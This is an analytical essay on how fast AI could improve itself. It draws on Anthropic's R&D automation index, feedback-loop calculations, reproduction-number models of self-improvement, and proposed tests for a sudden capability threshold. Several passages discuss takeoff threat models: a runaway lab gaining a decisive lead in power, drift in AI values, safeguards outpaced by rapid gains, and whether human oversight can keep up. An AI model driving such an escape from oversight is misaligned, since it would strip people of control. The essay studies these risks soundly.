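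Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, holds that one bad part can ruin a whole product. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the theory to automation. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time to do the others well, which can make that work more valuable. A company may then have little reason to automate one more task until it can automate several together. Adoption could therefore be abrupt even if AI improves smoothly.

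New ideas may get harder to find as well. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved steadily anyway, because the industry kept adding researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can even accelerate while each improvement takes more work, if more people work in parallel and share their methods. In the version of the example where skills get harder, people alone would need 40 years. With AI's help they need less than 17, and the last quarter is still the fastest.

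Research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, while most of the rest went to experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a laboratory with a million automated researchers may just have more experiments waiting for chips.

Better algorithms may not be much use without bigger training runs either. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, where *T* is the computing power used for training and *A* is the quality of the algorithms:

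capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until someone adds more computing power. Adding it could take time, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their factories, which took about forty years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

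Slow adoption doesn't stop AI from improving inside a laboratory, but it reduces the revenue that pays for chips. It may also limit what AI can learn. Some people think a system needs long experience with real problems to get good at solving them. If so, automated research alone wouldn't quickly produce general competence.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first, because computers can easily check whether a program runs faster. AI's skills would then become even more uneven, perhaps with breakthroughs in mathematics alongside slow progress in messier work.

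### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in the simplest version of their calculation it happens if:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about seven points. The process sustains itself if those seven points make AI useful enough to roughly triple research effort again, or increase it by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than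 Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so seven points would not quite double research effort.

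The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess of about a 1.55x speed-up. With that number, the same calculation gives less than 3% per point.

However, the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The engineers' estimate would then be above the threshold, while Redwood Research's would remain below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

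Anthropic now publishes a more direct measure of how much of its research AI does. Its index grades work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

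IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured its reliance on Claude. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much Anthropic relies on Claude for that kind of task.

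The index measures who does the work, not how quickly research advances, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. The rise from under 1% to 26% could also come from small improvements. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest gain in reliability could have moved a large group of them to AL4 together, much as all-or-nothing scoring made smooth gains in arithmetic look sudden.

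In the 1,000-skill example, an AI that did 26% of the work would raise the pace by 35%. That figure is only a rough guide to Anthropic's situation, because people still have to supervise the tasks that Claude leads, and Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

Some research skills have improved faster than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Their ability to decide what to do next in a research project has improved less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

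Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development, but predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. It argues that adding agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition. Agensh's software experiments fit this, since the gains shrank as the number of agents grew. But agents that coordinated better might waste less.

### Warning time and the size of the lead

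In the 1,000-skill example, dividing the number of missing skills by the current pace gives twice the time actually left. When the AI has 500 skills and gains 100 a year, this method gives five years, but the remaining skills take two and a half. At 750 skills, it gives fifteen months, but the rest take seven and a half months. Erdil's forecast for remote work, which extended the past rate of gaining competences, has the same weakness if existing skills speed up work on the missing ones.

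People could still test weaker systems first, but safeguards designed for an AI with half the skills would soon have to work for one with all of them.

The start of an acceleration may also be hard to see. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a ratio that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by the extra difficulty of making the next one. Improvements amplify each other when the ratio is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1. A ratio just above 1 looks like ordinary progress at first, while a laboratory that spends heavily can improve quickly with a ratio below 1, so the slope of a benchmark curve can't show whether the ratio has passed 1. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also warns that extreme scenarios may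 be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

Burtsev also shows that the time it takes to build each new model limits the speed of amplification. If *R* is the reproduction number, then however many researchers a laboratory has:

fastest possible growth rate = ln(R) / length of the development cycle

If *R* is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double. If a new model takes three months, the effect could double in about five. Developers would therefore give people more warning if they tested each new model for longer before using it for research.

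Better measurements would also help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, rather than staff. They also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether human oversight can keep up.

Small steps don't guarantee that rival projects will stay close together. Suppose two projects follow the 1,000-skill example six months apart and share nothing. One year after the leader starts, it is about 26 skills ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival still lacks 224 skills, or about 150 if a tenth of the work always stays with people. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies could become a large gap in power.

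Sharing improvements between laboratories would make a single runaway project less likely. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can be self-amplifying together even if none of them would be on its own. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Each laboratory's improvements would fade if it worked alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to be self-amplifying. Such a takeoff would be global because it depends on laboratories exchanging ideas, and it is close to what Hanson expects.

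Hanson thinks a global takeoff makes it harder to stop the values of AI in general from drifting. If a single AI system were far ahead, its designers might be able to prevent drift by keeping that system's values stable. With many systems of similar ability, preventing it would take strong global governance, which he doesn't expect to be easy to achieve soon.

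## Evidence that would separate gradual accumulation from an integration threshold

A company would get more warning of powerful AI if its models were gaining skills one at a time than if they were nearing an integration threshold. The evidence people cite most often doesn't distinguish between the two, because both positions predict it.

Average scores can rise smoothly under either gradual accumulation or an integration threshold. If a system gains skills separately, each one adds too little to the average to be visible. A system approaching a threshold could also improve steadily at everything that doesn't depend on the combination of skills it lacks. A jump on one benchmark doesn't distinguish the two either, since the score on a task with many parts can jump when the last weak part improves. A dominant general factor in the scores is also inconclusive, because one shared ability, overlapping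 skills, or heavy spending on every skill at once could produce it.

Four other measurements would tell us more.

| Measurement | If skills build up separately | At an integration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Success on whole tasks, compared with success on their parts | Close to what the parts predict, or a shortfall that shrinks slowly | The shortfall closes abruptly on most kinds of task, while scores on the parts barely move |
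| Data or computing power needed to teach a new skill | Level, or falling gradually and mostly for skills related to old ones | Collapses for nearly every skill |
| The weakest skills, from one generation of models to the next | Improve when developers train them | Most improve together, trained or not |
| Damage from removing one component | Limited to a few related skills | Spreads to nearly all skills, but only in systems past the threshold |

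### Whole tasks and their parts

Suppose a travel assistant finds the right flight 90% of the time and fills in the booking form correctly 80% of the time. Multiplying predicts that it will complete 72% of bookings. If it completes only 36%, its combination ratio is 0.5:

combination ratio = success on the whole task / product of success on the parts

If the next model scored 91% and 81% on the two parts of the booking task and completed 70% of bookings, the ratio of its completion rate to the product of its part scores would rise to 0.95, although the part scores had barely improved. A similar rise on most kinds of task in one generation would be hard to explain without an integration threshold.

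To run this test, researchers need scores for whole tasks and for the skills that make them up, across many kinds of task and several model generations. The main confound is that the list of skills may be incomplete. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of the problem. A model that practises each step alone never has to decide what to do next halfway through a job, so it could score perfectly on every step and still make those decisions arbitrarily badly. Choosing the next step may be one more skill to test, or it may be the integration that the threshold view describes.

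*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model fails a whole problem although it can do every step. If the chance of solving the whole problem were the product of the chances of doing each step, this would almost never happen. For Llama 3 models, the failure rate was 72% with one billion parameters and 39% with 405 billion. For OLMo 2 models, it fell from 74% with one billion parameters to 49% with 32 billion. Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion, and reasoning before answering didn't always eliminate these failures. This looks like slow improvement, but the figures cover only four kinds of task and compare models of different sizes, so they can't rule out a sudden change in a later generation.

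*When Skills Fail to Compose* applied the product rule directly. All 27 pairs of digit skills fell significantly short of its prediction on all four models. Larger models in the same family did no better at applying both skills at once. Average success was 6.4% at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.3% at 1.5 billion and 0.9% at 7 billion, though one training run at the largest size had failed.

The pattern was more hopeful when the models received documents explaining how to edit a record, instead of learned blocks. Pairs of skills still interfered in 4 of 4 cases at the smallest size, 9 of 12 at the middle one and 10 of 29 at the largest. Different pairs qualified for the test at each size, so the trend is only suggestive. How a tester presents the parts also matters. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that showing a model examples of simple tasks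 could make it worse at a task that combined them.

### The cost of the next skill

If an AI accumulates skills one by one, each new skill should take about as much training as the last, or less if it resembles skills the AI already has. Past a threshold of the kind Byrnes expects, nearly every new skill should take far less training.

The closest existing test is Marosi and Antal (2026), *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models on records of real games. The models read every move, but their predictions were excluded from training whenever the player to move was in check, which was about 7% of positions. Marosi and Antal later included those predictions and measured how much data each model needed to reach a set standard of legal replies, compared with a model of the same size trained from scratch.

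The most advanced version of each model needed less than 1% as much data, or 3.1–7.5% counting the warm-up steps that restart training. The data needed also fell steadily with general progress. If the probability that a normally trained model at the same stage gives to legal replies rose from 73% to 88%, the data needed to teach the hidden skill would fall about tenfold. The rate of decline was similar for web text but slower, about fourfold, for strings that describe molecules.

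A gradual fall in the data needed to learn something new can look sudden. Marosi and Antal trained models with 7 billion parameters on web text without letting them learn from statements of countries' capitals. At three successive points late in training, one model needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the data needed to learn the capitals from scratch. Anyone who saw only the last two figures might report a threshold, but the amounts stayed fairly close to a line fitted to results from much smaller models.

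The researchers also checked whether the models had simply become better learners. In chess, they taught a scrambled rule, which replaced each correct reply with another move according to a fixed code. The two rules were equally hard to learn from scratch, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled one. Scrambling the list of capitals multiplied the data needed by 12 at the final checkpoint, compared with 1.3 from scratch. Even so, the final checkpoint needed only about a tenth to a sixth as much data to learn the scrambled list as a model starting from scratch. The models had become quicker at learning arbitrary facts, but much of the saving in data came from relevant knowledge.

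These results fit poorly with a strict version of the skill-by-skill view, in which each new skill takes as much training as the last. They don't show a threshold either, because the reduction in training grew gradually and was largest for skills related to what the models already knew.

The main confound is a skill that the model already has in some hidden form. Chess models that had learned to answer checks and then lost the skill through further training relearned it with 5 to 20 times less data than models that had never had it. Companies train models to withhold some abilities, so an outsider could easily mistake the recovery of a withheld ability for fast learning of a new one.

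### Skills nobody trained

Crossing a threshold should also improve skills that developers neglected. Testing this requires a record of what each generation of models was trained on, which companies rarely publish, and a careful way to remove the common trend.

Suppose a company's models have gained about 5 points per generation on each of 20 skills, and the next model gains 20 points on all of them, including six that nobody worked on. Each skill has gained about 15 points more than the earlier trend predicts. The expected gain has to be estimated from earlier generations, because subtracting the new generation's own average gain removes the jump that would suggest a threshold. The six weakest skills also need retesting, since some will have scored badly through bad luck and will tend to do better next time even if the model hasn't changed.

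Researchers can avoid the problem of secret training data by withholding skills on purpose. In one of Marosi and Antal's experiments, a small chess model that had never seen a check practised 3,072 replies to checks from a knight. On new knight checks, the probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90%. On checks that could only be answered by blocking, which never works against a knight, it fell from 39% to 35%. The model got better at answering knight checks but not at blocking, which fits the skill-by-skill view. However, it had under ten million parameters, and the much larger model that practised office work did improve at coding.

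### Removing one component

Researchers can also disable part of a network and see which skills suffer. Widespread damage is hard to interpret, because a part can be necessary for every skill without producing any of them, just as a computer's programs all need its power cable. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends two controls: removing increasing amounts of a component to see how the damage grows, and comparing that damage with the effects of removals elsewhere that harm the model's overall predictions equally.

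Disabling part of a language model sometimes does specific damage and sometimes does broader damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling attention, which moves information between words, caused a different pattern of language problems from disabling the layers that process each word's position separately. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for attention heads whose removal would imitate one of two human language disorders, Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Typically, about half of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one. On new questions, the damaged models typically got 4 of 15 short answers right, compared with 8.5 before, but only 1 of 184 longer answers showed the intended disorder.

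*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a workspace in Claude that is the best candidate for a component many skills need. Suppressing the workspace barely affected performance on five of the study's fourteen tasks and pushed it well below a smaller model's on seven. The other two tasks used the same arithmetic problems, and suppression did much less harm in the one that let the model write out its steps.

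Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example of a model depending on its workspace for some tasks but not others. Researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

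One component supports about half of the tested skills, more than a simple version of piecemeal accumulation predicts but less than "nearly all". To show a threshold, researchers would also have to find that suppressing the workspace did little harm in earlier models and a lot in later ones, with a sudden change between them.

### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two positions:

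new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if there is a threshold / probability if there isn't)

The following probabilities are invented. Suppose we give the threshold view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Researchers then find that the combination ratio has jumped on most kinds of task. We think this had a 40% chance of happening if there is a threshold and a 10% chance if skills accumulate separately. In the second case, the ratio could jump because, for instance, the testers had left out an important part. The odds quadruple to 1 to 1, so the threshold view now has a 50% chance.

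Next, several neglected skills improve together, and we give this result the same probabilities, 40% and 10%. If the two results are independent, the odds quadruple again to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Two results that both favor a threshold probably aren't independent evidence. A company that secretly bought training data for hundreds of skills could have produced both without any threshold. After seeing the first result, we might therefore put the chance of the second at 50% if skills accumulate separately and 60% if there is a threshold. The second result then multiplies the odds of a threshold by only 1.2, which raises its probability from 50% to about 55%. Similarly, ten benchmarks that all jump with the same new model may provide little more evidence than one.

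### When the threshold is still ahead

Defenders of an integration threshold have no agreed account of which parts must come together, so they cannot say how many are missing. They can only watch for the abilities that integration would produce, which would not appear until the last part was in place. They would expect years of steady progress before the threshold, so such progress is weak evidence against them.

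Steady progress still counts a little against the threshold view if its defenders say how likely a jump is in a given period. Suppose the chance of a jump in each generation is 10% if the threshold view is right and zero if the accumulation view is right. Five generations without a jump would then lower our credence in the threshold view from 20% to about 13%. If its defenders give no probability for any period, no amount of steady progress can count against their view, and they can't claim much credit for its being consistent with that progress.

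Ordinary scores may also fail to show how close a system is to gaining a skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that did very badly at a hidden skill and tried to predict which of each pair would learn it with less training. Predictions from the models' current scores were right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Predictions from a measure based on how well a normally trained model did at the same stage were right 85% of the time. So a rapid gain can have early signs, but outsiders who see only benchmark scores would miss them.

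The skill-by-skill view is also hard to test, because a defender can usually divide a jump into smaller steps afterwards. When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets that would separate their views, they struggled to find disagreements that events would settle in time.

### Tests people named in advance

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, about whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard, or very abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. That implies he thought a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not. He also said the result would reveal little about whether progress is smooth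 in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems.

Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed that its model used only general-purpose techniques, which would make its result better evidence of broad ability than one from a program built for the contest. But an AI had reached silver standard a year earlier, and neither 2025 system solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving. The result looks less like a jump than like steady progress that came sooner than he expected.

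*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a broader list of tests. Narayanan expects AI to learn many real jobs slowly, because it has to practise them inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. Cotra thinks that training on games, code and simulations might transfer well enough to make most of this workplace practice unnecessary. She imagined that ten million rounds of video games might reduce the examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Marosi and Antal found reductions that large before counting the warm-up steps, but only for a chess skill in models that had trained on chess.

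Cotra also suspected that AI was unreliable because it lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from little data. If so, AI might become reliable without years of practice at each job, which is close to what people who expect an integration threshold predict. Narayanan thought a long delay was more likely, but agreed that it wasn't logically necessary.

Cotra proposed the first two results below, and Narayanan agreed that they would change his views. He suggested the other two himself. The record so far is mixed:

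- **A general assistant that can send emails and book flights without special preparation.** Agents have become much better at operating computers since 2025. But companies buy training environments for this kind of work, so a good assistant wouldn't by itself show that skills transfer.
- **AI companies trusting their systems with broad decisions, such as what to buy.** Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, but with human supervision, and this was research rather than running the company.
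- **A real-world skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding.** Outsiders can't easily check this without knowing what the developers trained on.
- **Human-level fluency in an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook alone.** Cotra had seen a paper that tried something similar, but the model didn't become fluent. Nobody seems to have shown it since.

Narayanan would rather judge whole worldviews against a collection of such indicators than rely on a few precise yes-or-no questions. The worked example suggests a limit to this, because indicators that share a cause provide less evidence than their number implies. Hanson's citation test would add fairly independent evidence, but he never gave the figures for machine learning.

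He also raised a problem with testing whether an AI can run a successful company. Success in business depends on having an advantage over competitors, and if everyone can use the same AI, no copy of it has one. An AI with every skill the job requires could therefore fail Byrnes's test of growing a company to a billion dollars in revenue because its rivals were using AI too.
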